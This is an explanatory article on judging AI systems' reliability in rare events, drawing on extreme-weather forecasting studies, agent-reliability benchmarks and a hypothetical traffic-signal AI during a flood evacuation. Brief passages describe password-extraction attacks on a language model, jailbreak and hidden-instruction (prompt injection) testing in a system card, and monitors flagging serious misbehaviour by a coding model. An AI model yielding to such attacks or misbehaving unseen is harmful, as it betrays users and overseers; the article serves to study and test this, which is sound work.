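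Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that the dataset marks as toxic. The score was based on the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the worst of the next 2,050 by a factor of about 60. This suggests that extrapolating even to a set about eight times the size of the sample is not always safe. However, an offensive first word is a minor failure, and larger commercial models may have tails of a different shape.

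### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum responded to bad forecasts by changing the model, whereas forecasters usually improve the method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small sample and a large remainder, used the sample to forecast the highest scores in the remainder, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

They tested this in two artificial settings. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it, and about 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. In the other, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. In both settings, the small sample usually contained none of the rare tasks, while the remaining tasks usually included at least one.

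The new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 on the grid, so the errors themselves fell by factors of roughly eight and four. In the password game, ordinary safety training, which only lowered the probability of leaking the password, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. On the grid, ordinary training for better performance did about as well as the new training, cutting the squared error by a factor of 15. When both also used a simple correction learned from earlier forecasts, the new training cut the squared error on the grid by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

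A forecast of a model's failures can become more accurate while the model becomes less safe. Schwarzer and Niekum normally restricted the training so that it only pushed risk scores down. In a password-game run without that restriction, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, partly because the model had become riskier. Its highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the restriction, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

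A gentler version of the training on the toxic prompts, intended to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Despite these results, developers still need to know what the rare tasks look like. The training sets contained the rare attacks and the trap-filled grids, and the new tasks in the evaluation were of the same kinds. The training is useful to a developer who can collect a large and varied set of prompts once and later wants to make forecasts from small samples. It may not help with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

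### What no curve can supply

No curve can supply information about a kind of input missing from the sample. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a version of this. They construct two distributions of scores that are almost identical by two standard measures of difference, but whose highest scores in a large enough deployment can be made to differ by any amount. One distribution has an extra group of very high scores that makes up two in every N inputs, where N is the size of the deployment. A small sample from either distribution will probably look the same, so a forecaster who sees only the sample has no basis for telling them apart.

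Checking the fitted line against held-back data does not solve this problem. A developer can fit the line to 1,000 prompts and compare its forecast with the results of another 100,000, much as Jones and colleagues did. If the forecast is accurate, the line probably holds for kinds of prompt that turn up at least once in several tens of thousands. The check provides almost no evidence about a kind that turns up once in 100 million, because the second set almost certainly lacks it too.

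Testers can add difficult prompts and use *importance sampling* to correct for how much more common those prompts are in the test than in use. But somebody first has to find or invent the right kind of prompt.

A kind of input missing from the test can only raise the true worst case, so a high forecast deserves more trust than a low one. If the line gives the worst of ten billion prompts a 50% chance of producing a harmful response, the developer has a good reason to fix the model, even though noise or curvature may have inflated the figure. A forecast of 2% is some evidence about the kinds of prompt in the test, but the developer still needs a separate reason to believe that the ten billion include no worse kind.

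## What tests of AI models in rare conditions have found

A developer usually cannot check how an AI model handles a kind of input missing from its training data, because nobody has examples to test it on. Weather researchers have detailed records of the whole atmosphere over several decades, so they can leave the most extreme weather out of a model's training data and then test the model on it.

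Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, and repeat the step to forecast further ahead. Physics-based models calculate future states from equations of atmospheric motion.

AI weather models have a better record in everyday conditions than physics-based models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare the two. It cites a test in which the AI model GraphCast beat ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

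### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained the AI model FourCastNet on five versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In the tropics, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly indicates a storm of Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa indicates Category 5, the strongest class.

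| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the data, but no strong tropical cyclones | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter of the data | Much too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | The same, but only for that ocean | Partly successful in that ocean |
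| None in the North Atlantic | The same, but only for that ocean | Partly successful in that ocean |

They trained five models on each version, from different random starting points, and tested all 25 on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h within a day in 2023. The models trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data produced 255 forecasts each, and in almost all of them Lee reached Category 5, about a day late. The models trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly. They predicted only a moderate storm, with pressure above 980 hPa for the whole five days.

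The same happened across all 20 test storms. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths they had been trained on. The random removal shows that the missing storms were the cause, not the smaller amount of data.

The usual scores did not reveal this. The models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well.

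Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, which takes relatively little computing power to train, and only one type of extreme weather. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they say models might learn to predict some other extremes from milder examples.

### New to a place or new to the model

The models trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better. They forecast that every Category 5 test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and they often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, the model trained without strong storms from that ocean did about as well as the one trained on everything. It had apparently learned about strong cyclones from those in other oceans.

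The training data for the models trained without strong tropical cyclones still included many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the models with strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy mainly from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently. An assessor who checked only whether a pressure lay within the training range would have found nothing unusual about a Category 5 storm.

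An event can therefore be new to a place without being new to the model. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), by Sun, Hassanzadeh and two colleagues, uses *translocation* to mean forecasting such an event by learning from similar events elsewhere, and reserves *extrapolation* for learning about a strong event from weaker ones.

One test case is the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall averaged over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. The AI model GraphCast nevertheless forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. The training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain or more, but in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

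This makes translocation likely but does not prove it. Proof would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which was too expensive. The study found that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai drew on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, so the model at least had a way to use distant examples. Similar events elsewhere in the data may make a good forecast possible, but they don't guarantee one. FuXi, a second AI model trained on the same historical data, forecast less than 33 mm of rain five days ahead.

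### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every heat, cold and wind record broken on land outside Antarctica in 2020, a larger sample than single storms provide. They divided the land into grid cells and counted a record whenever a cell was hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. This gave them 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

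Over all days, the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length, and the gap was widest for forecasts only a few days ahead. The result was the same in 2018.

The AI models forecast too few weather records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near the local maximum. The models also tended to miss the same records, so a second AI model would have been a poor backup.

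One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so the number of independent tests may be much smaller than the number of records. Some records also fell within the overall range of the training data. For example, an 18°C day in January can break a city's January record even if the city has many such days in May. The study is therefore strong evidence that these models did badly in weather that was extreme for the place and season, but weaker evidence about how they perform in weather more extreme than anything in the training data.

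### Why the scoring changed the verdict

The three AI models issue one forecast for each place and time, and their developers trained them largely to minimize average squared error. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026) that this makes the comparison with HRES unfair.

Suppose the record high is 38°C, and tomorrow's high has a 70% chance of being 34°C and a 30% chance of being 40°C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 35.8°C. A model that always forecasts the mean will never forecast a record in this situation, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it might forecast 40°C about 30% of the time. It would then seem better at predicting records, even though it had no more information than the model.

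An *ensemble* avoids the problem by producing many forecasts from slightly different starting points or with random variations. If 15 out of 50 forecasts reach 40°C, the ensemble gives a record a 30% chance. One can then use the *Brier score*, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. In the example, the ensemble scores 0.21 on average. Treating the mean forecast as a firm "no" scores 0.30, and treating a single random run as a firm "yes" or "no" scores 0.42. Lower is better, so the ranking by Brier score is the opposite of what one would get by asking which of the two single forecasts ever predicts a record.

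Wessel and colleagues compared how well ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two AI ensembles, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, forecast heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on its earlier errors, which makes it closer to what weather services publish.

| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
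|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. A forecaster using the uncorrected physics-based ensemble would have had no warning of about two in five records, compared with roughly one in seven for a forecaster using WeatherNext2.

The corrected ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext2, so most of the misses before correction came from a flaw that simple statistics could fix. The forecasts were too similar to one another and often too cool. But the correction made the ensemble predict too many records. They occurred only 0.72 times as often as it predicted, compared with 0.97 times for WeatherNext2, which is why the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

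### What the reply leaves unsettled

The argument about means explains why the AI models in the earlier study forecast too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the record days. In the example, the mean forecast is 4.2 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 40°C. A random run is exactly right on 30% of those days and 6 degrees too low on the rest, which gives a root mean square error of 5.0 degrees. If HRES had only been picking one possible outcome, its errors would have been larger than the AI models', even on record days. Either HRES had better information, or its forecasts tended to be too warm, or the AI models' means were too low specifically in these situations.

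The second possibility is the *forecaster's dilemma*. Someone who predicts extreme heat every day looks accurate if we check only the days with extreme heat. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule this out by also comparing a version of GraphCast with HRES when both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. In another test, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts to see how many records it could predict at a given rate of false alarms. HRES again did better. But the adjustment was the same for every day of a month in a given place, so it could not account for anything a model might have learned about how uncertain a particular day was.

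The results also depend on the reference data. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis for their main results. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on some measures and worse on others. Against 5,778 weather stations, they again did better, but by a smaller margin: 50–52% of the records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The station comparison is probably the fairest, and it shows that the AI ensembles have a real advantage but that all the ensembles miss many records.

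Wessel and colleagues covered one year and one variable, and they say their results do not rule out limits on what AI models can forecast beyond their training data. Both studies can therefore be right, because AI models may extrapolate poorly and still give better probabilities of record heat than a physics-based ensemble that also has flaws. Messori and colleagues still consider physics-based models the best for record-breaking events, but they note that nearly all the evidence concerns AI models that issue a single forecast. According to Physics World, the team behind the earlier study is now testing probabilistic AI models in the same way.

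The result for heat may not carry over to cold. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measures how much AI models understate extreme temperatures. In forecasts five days ahead, they did so about two to five times as strongly in cold events, including the Texas freeze of February 2021, as in heatwaves. The differences between models depended more on how developers had trained them than on the type of network.

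The Texas freeze also shows that testing on a single event establishes little about whether AI or physics-based models forecast better. Messori and colleagues cite one study in which the AI model Aurora matched an American physics-based model a day ahead but fell further behind it as forecasts lengthened to seven days. They cite another in which GraphCast and Pangu-Weather beat HRES on the same storm at several forecast lengths.

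### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it assigned to the places where the storm went. In 2025, the AI model FGN beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, and GenCast, another AI model, beat it on 78%.

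Both AI models also located the strongest winds more accurately, but they underestimated the speed of those winds in forecasts of up to several days. The peak winds in the physics-based forecasts were within 10% of the reference on average. The AI ensembles' uncertainty estimates were also inaccurate.

A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds. Every day of training data helps a model learn to forecast these winds, and that skill is useful in any storm. Peak strength depends on processes near the centre of intense cyclones, which are much rarer in the data. This would explain why models that forecast everyday weather well also forecast a cyclone's path well, but not its strength.

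*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better overall than physics-based models from 2020 to 2024, but not rare paths with a sudden turn, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A forecaster who chose a model by its average accuracy on paths would have picked the worse one for Khanun.

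The AI models had trained on strong cyclones from earlier years, so the cyclone benchmark did not test extrapolation. The benchmark also included only cyclones that occurred, so it could not show how often a model predicts one that never forms.

### Generating storms beyond a withheld boundary

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the FourCastNet experiment. Its model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a storm and generates many ways it might continue. The team ranked storms in southeast Texas by duration and peak rainfall combined, and withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

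StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the storm's duration and its peak rainfall. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more extreme, although a steady fall would be expected if the model could not go beyond its training data.

However, StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. The researchers instructed it to produce an extreme storm, using a description based on the training data, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme without being given that information. The boundary also applied to the combination of duration and rainfall, so StormGen's training data could have included long storms and intense storms separately.

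StormGen also errs in the opposite direction. Given one hour of Harvey's rain, it generated 64 continuations. Their median rainfall over the next 24 hours was 268 mm for an area north of central Houston, compared with a reference value of 168 mm. One in ten exceeded about 460 mm. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to make storms too long and too wet, and that its output needs correction before anyone uses it to estimate how often such storms occur. Engineers can use these storms to test whether a drainage system would cope, since the storms only need to be possible for that purpose, but forecasters also need to know how likely they are.

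### Do ordinary test scores predict scores under changed conditions?

Hardly anyone can retrain a commercial AI model with selected data removed, so most buyers have only its test scores. Some evidence suggests that these scores help predict how a model will perform under changed conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested many image classifiers on standard test images and on images from changed conditions, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object or satellite pictures from later years. Models that scored higher on the standard images usually scored higher on the changed ones too, and the results often fell close to a straight line when the two scores were plotted on a suitable scale. Most models still scored lower on the changed images than on the standard ones.

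This supports choosing the model with the higher standard score, but it doesn't show that the chosen model is good enough. That depends on the height of the line, which one can find only by testing some models under the changed conditions, so it is unknown for a rare event that nobody has tested. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including some artificially corrupted images and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

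In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that models that do better on data like their training data ("in distribution", or ID) sometimes even do worse on data unlike it ("out of distribution", or OOD). They deliberately trained a varied set of models, and argue that earlier studies missed such cases by comparing models that were too similar.

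The tissue slides suggest how this can happen. Suppose slides with tumours are slightly darker in the hospitals that supplied the training data. A model that uses both darkness and cell shape will score higher in those hospitals than one that uses only shape. In a hospital that uses a different stain, darkness misleads the first model, so the second does better. A developer who keeps whichever model scores best on the standard test will keep the one that also uses darkness.

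### Equal scores, different models

Models with the same score on a standard test can also behave differently under other conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many such models. The test then does not determine which of them the developer gets.

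One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In a simple model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

Suppose that early data show growth of 0.2 per day. This fits β = 0.4 with D = 5, but it fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 equally well. If R = βD is the number of people whom each case infects at the start, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

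1 − (1 + ln R)/R

In the first case R is 2 and infections peak at 15% of the population, while in the second R is 3 and they peak at 30%. No amount of early data on the number infected would distinguish the two cases, although the second requires twice as many hospital beds. A separate measurement of how long people stay infectious would show which is correct.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in much larger models. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost identically on the standard test, but their scores on pixelated images varied more than ten times as much. A developer who had trained one copy and checked only its standard score would not have known whether it was one of the better or worse copies on pixelated images.

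Retraining a model several times on the same data is another way to look for errors on rare inputs. If the copies agree on the standard test but disagree about a rare input, at least one of them must be wrong about it. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because the data they share may have a gap.

### Language models and agents

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single test score may not show how dependable they are. This matters most for *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, independent of its other attempts. The second always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task eight times, the first has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding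 every time, and the second has a 90% chance.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) made this a standard measure in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent gives the same results in repeated runs, whether it still succeeds after small changes to its task or tools, whether its confidence matches how often it succeeds, and how harmful its failures are. Across 14 models and two sets of tasks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

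*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, ranked tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. It then estimated the task lengths at which each model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Both lengths had doubled about every seven months, so on this measure reliability rose as fast as capability, but from a much lower level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about an hour and an 80% chance on tasks of about 15 minutes.

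If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, the same model would have reached 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. Tests of ordinary size can hardly check this extrapolation into the tail, but it shows how far a model that can do an hour's work may be from doing that work reliably without supervision.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. An agent that learns to do longer tasks will succeed more often on a task of any given length, which METR counts as progress at both the 50% and 80% success rates. Rabanser and colleagues also ask whether the remaining failures are consistent, predictable and mild, and an agent's average success rate can improve without its failures becoming more so.

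METR's approach uses a task's length as a guide to its difficulty. Length does track difficulty on average, but models can fail on tasks that people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that the models they tested made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even though newer models had become better at hard questions.

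The mistakes may lie in the tests. To address this, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, went through questions from 15 popular tests and corrected or removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers. Leading models still made mistakes on simple tasks, including arithmetic problems for primary school pupils. So a model that solves harder problems will not necessarily solve every easier one, at least if "easier" means easier for people.

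Running an agent many times shows how consistent it is under the test conditions, which may not include rare ones. Consistency in rare conditions is valuable only if the agent is consistently right. When FourCastNet was trained without strong cyclones, all its forecasts for the start of Hurricane Lee's intensification to Category 5 wrongly predicted that the storm would weaken.

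## Evidence that would justify trusting an AI system in rare events

Weather researchers could test a model on real cyclones withheld from its training. But most developers have no records of the rare event, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, and the kind they need depends on what they are assuming.

Suppose a city has twenty districts, and a separate copy of an AI system controls the traffic signals in each. The copies have handled two rush hours every working day for two years, about 20,000 in total, without a serious fault. The city lies on a river that sometimes floods, and the council is considering whether to leave the AI in charge of the signals during an evacuation.

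By the rule of three, the record puts an upper limit of about 1.5 in 10,000 on the chance of a serious fault per rush hour. The record contains no evacuations, so it provides no direct evidence about them. The rush-hour figure also assumes that the twenty copies fail independently, although they share software and face the same weather on any given evening. If they always failed together, the record would amount to only 1,000 trials, and the limit would rise to 3 in 1,000.

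| What the council would be assuming | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| An evacuation can defeat the AI only in ways that rush hours also test | A list of the ways signals can fail in an evacuation, and tests that set off each one |
| The AI's usual responses still help | Simulated evacuations with and without each response |
| The tests include the unusual inputs that matter | A deliberate search for inputs that make the AI fail |
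| The twenty copies fail independently | Tests that put all twenty through the same evacuation at once |
| Results under moderate stress predict results under severe stress | Correct predictions at levels of stress that nobody used in development |

### Defining failure and tracing the response

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. The city's log counts a serious fault when a junction stays blocked for more than 15 minutes or crossing streams of traffic both get a green light. But in an evacuation, people must get out before the water arrives. The AI could avoid both faults and still take twelve hours to empty an area that floods in eight. The council therefore defines an evacuation as failed if cars are still trying to leave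 after eight hours.

Engineers can then check whether the AI's usual response helps. During rush hour, it gives more green time to the road with the longest queue, which works as long as the cars have somewhere to go. In an evacuation, the road beyond the junction may be full. Cars then enter on green, stop in the middle and block the cross street, and more green time makes this worse. Engineers can test for this before they simulate a whole evacuation by feeding the AI data from a junction with a full exit road and seeing what it does.

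### Simulated evacuations

If an AI completes 30 simulated evacuations without a failure, its failure rate is unlikely to exceed about 10%. With 300, that bound falls to about 1%. Both figures assume that the simulator accurately represents real evacuations and that the runs are independent.

Varying the drivers' behaviour at random can easily turn ten flood scenarios into 300 runs. But if the outcome depends mostly on which roads are under water, an AI that passes every run has passed only about ten tests, and the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 26%.

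More runs also don't reduce doubts about the simulator. Suppose the council is 90% confident in it, and thinks that if the simulator is wrong, the AI might fail in half of all real evacuations. If we treat the limits for a faithful simulator as the actual failure rates, the overall chance of failure is about 14% after 30 clean runs, 5.9% after 300 and 5.1% after 3,000. After the first few hundred runs, the council would learn more by comparing the simulator with real traffic than by adding runs.

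### Importance sampling

Testers can make better use of each run by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If the testers make n runs, the estimated failure rate is

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ F(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

The sum is over the test runs. P(x) is how often scenario x occurs in real evacuations, Q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, and F(x) is 1 if the AI fails in that run and 0 otherwise.

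Suppose a bridge closes in 1% of evacuations, and the AI fails in 20% of those and in no others. Its true failure rate is 0.2%. A thousand randomly chosen runs would include about ten bridge closures and two failures, with a 14% chance of no failures. If the testers instead close the bridge in 90% of the runs, about 180 runs fail. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, corrects for the extra closures and gives an estimate of 180 × 0.011/1,000, or 0.2%. Random sampling would need about 110,000 runs to be as precise.

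The method can mislead if the testers have concentrated on the wrong danger. Suppose floodwater makes the road sensors report empty roads in another 0.5% of evacuations, all with the bridge open, and the AI fails every time, raising its true failure rate to 0.7%. Only about 100 of the 1,000 runs leave the bridge open, and there is a 60% chance that none of those has flooded sensors. If none does, the estimate stays near 0.2%, with a misleadingly small margin of error. A thousand random runs would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one with flooded sensors.

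If a single run has flooded sensors, it gets a weight of 9.9 and raises the estimate to about 1.2%. The estimates are therefore right on average, but most are too low and a few are much too high. If the simulator never floods the sensors, even the average is wrong. Keeping half the runs at the true frequencies is a sensible precaution, since it gives a 92% chance of including at least one run with flooded sensors.

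Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, show that using AI forecasts to sample rare events can work well but can also mislead. They started 400 simulations of a summer month in a climate model. At set times, an AI weather model forecast which simulations were heading towards a heatwave. The method then copied those, stopped simulations less likely to produce one, and adjusted the probabilities to account for this selection. Its estimates agreed with a reference set of 50,000 ordinary simulations, even for heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often.

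Lancelin and colleagues also tried the usual guide for such searches, which uses current heat to predict later heat. The search missed the paths that lead to the worst heatwaves. For heatwaves rarer than about once in 100 years, its estimates levelled off, falsely suggesting that heatwaves could not get any hotter. This error would have been hard to recognize without the 50,000 simulations.

Lancelin and colleagues found that the AI weather model alone gave wrong estimates of how often heatwaves occur, even for those that happen about once every ten years. It still worked well as a guide for the climate model's simulations, because it only had to pick out the promising ones. So an AI model that developers can't trust to estimate a risk may still help them find it. But the study did not test whether the climate model produces heatwaves as often as the real atmosphere does.

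OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a language model released in September 2026, includes tests built from difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. They cannot be converted to average failure rates without weighting each type of case by how common it is. OpenAI also ran the model on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in a simulation, which is closer to a sample of ordinary use. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That result supports a comparison between the two models on coding work at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence about unusual situations elsewhere.

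### Deliberately made extremes

Testers can also search for an extreme case without estimating how likely it is. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022. They made small changes to the weather two days earlier, then repeatedly adjusted those changes to bring a stronger storm to the part of the US coast that Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012. After 1,000 rounds, the simulated Fiona turned west as Sandy had and became stronger than Sandy, with a central pressure of 919 hPa compared with 940 hPa. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a comparable storm.

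Hakim and Agrawal stress that such storms are plausible but that the method does not show how probable they are. They add that their weather model is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and that they do not know how much this matters.

The city could use the same approach by starting with an evacuation that the AI handles well and searching for the smallest change that makes the AI fail. If closing one side street is enough, the AI is fragile, however many random tests it has passed. If the smallest change the search finds is closing six main roads at once, the council can ask whether any flood would close them all.

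A search that finds no failure is informative only if it is good at finding failures. Testers can check this by planting a known weakness in a copy of the AI and seeing whether the search finds it.

### Fault injection and full-scale drills

In *fault injection*, testers cause faults on purpose, such as freezing a sensor at its last reading, delaying messages between districts or cutting the power to a junction. For each fault, they record whether the AI detects it, how long that takes and whether the signals end up in a safe state.

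The testers can simulate the fault instead of waiting for it to occur. Suppose power cuts hit the signals in 5% of evacuations. If the AI copes with all 60 simulated evacuations that include a power cut, its failure rate in such evacuations is at most about 5%. Power cuts then add at most about 5% × 5%, or 0.25 percentage points, to its overall failure rate. Testers who chose evacuations at random would need about 1,200 runs to see 60 power cuts.

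Pan and colleagues treat error injection as a form of accelerated testing for AI, and it has a similar weakness, because an artificial fault may cause a different failure from the real one. An unplugged sensor sends nothing, while a flooded sensor may report an empty road. An AI that handles the missing signal perfectly could still act on the false one. Real floods may also cause several faults at once. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs, so testers should start with faults that share a cause, such as failures of the sensors and power supply on one low-lying street.

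A full-scale drill also tests the people and equipment that a simulator can only approximate. On a quiet Sunday, the city could close the centre and have police, bus drivers and several thousand volunteers rehearse an evacuation. Three successful drills would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 63%, so drills are useful mainly for correcting the simulator. If it assumes that police can take over a junction in five minutes, but the drill shows they need twenty, every simulated evacuation that depended on a police takeover was too optimistic.

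The drill should cover all twenty districts at once, because a drill in one district wouldn't reveal that all the copies call the same two control-room operators for help. Waymo had a similar problem in the San Francisco power cut. Volunteers on a dry Sunday also behave differently from parents in a flood, many of whom will first drive into the danger area to collect their children from school.

### The held-out severity test

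A developer who claims that results under moderate stress predict results under severe stress can put the claim to a *held-out severity test*:

1. Rank past cases by how severe they were, and keep the most severe out of training and tuning.
2. Stop changing the system.
3. Write down a prediction for the severe level, with a margin of error.
4. Run the system at that level and compare the result with the prediction.

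Suppose the AI has run the traffic signals on evenings when 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 cars left the city centre after an event, and the traffic took 1.5, 3 and 4.5 hours to clear. Every summer about 80,000 cars leave after a fireworks display, and the developer has excluded all earlier displays from the AI's development. A straight line through these three results predicts that the traffic will take 6 hours to clear after this year's display. For an evacuation with 100,000 cars, it predicts 7.5 hours, just within the council's limit of eight.

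If the roads clear in about 6 hours, the trend line has held one step beyond the data, and the evacuation is one step further. If they take 9 hours, queues have probably begun to block one another, and the AI would almost certainly exceed the time limit with 100,000 cars. A result of 4 hours would be better for drivers, but it would also show that the developer does not understand what determines the clearing time.

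A version of FourCastNet that researchers trained without strong cyclones would have failed such a test, despite scoring well on weaker cyclones. The fireworks are still an imperfect test, because a flood is a different kind of event. On a fireworks night, no roads are under water and most drivers know the way.

A developer can use each severe level as a test only once. If the AI does badly on the fireworks night and the developer retrains it on that night's data, next year's fireworks are no longer outside what it was developed on. The developer then needs a different severe case to find out whether the AI has improved generally or only learned to handle fireworks.

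Developers can hold out a kind of case from training, as well as a level of severity. OpenAI tests its models against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful help from a model that should refuse. For GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Resisting these prompts is better evidence that a model will resist new attacks than resisting familiar ones, though a human attacker may think of something that the attacking models would not.

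OpenAI also reports how often GPT-6 Astra resists every attack in a series, which is much harder than resisting one. The model resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in third-party material. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, the model would have a 12% chance of resisting 1,000 in a row.

### Near-miss records

The rush-hour record may contain evidence about evacuations beyond the count of serious faults, such as *near misses*, when the system almost failed or would have failed if somebody had not stepped in.

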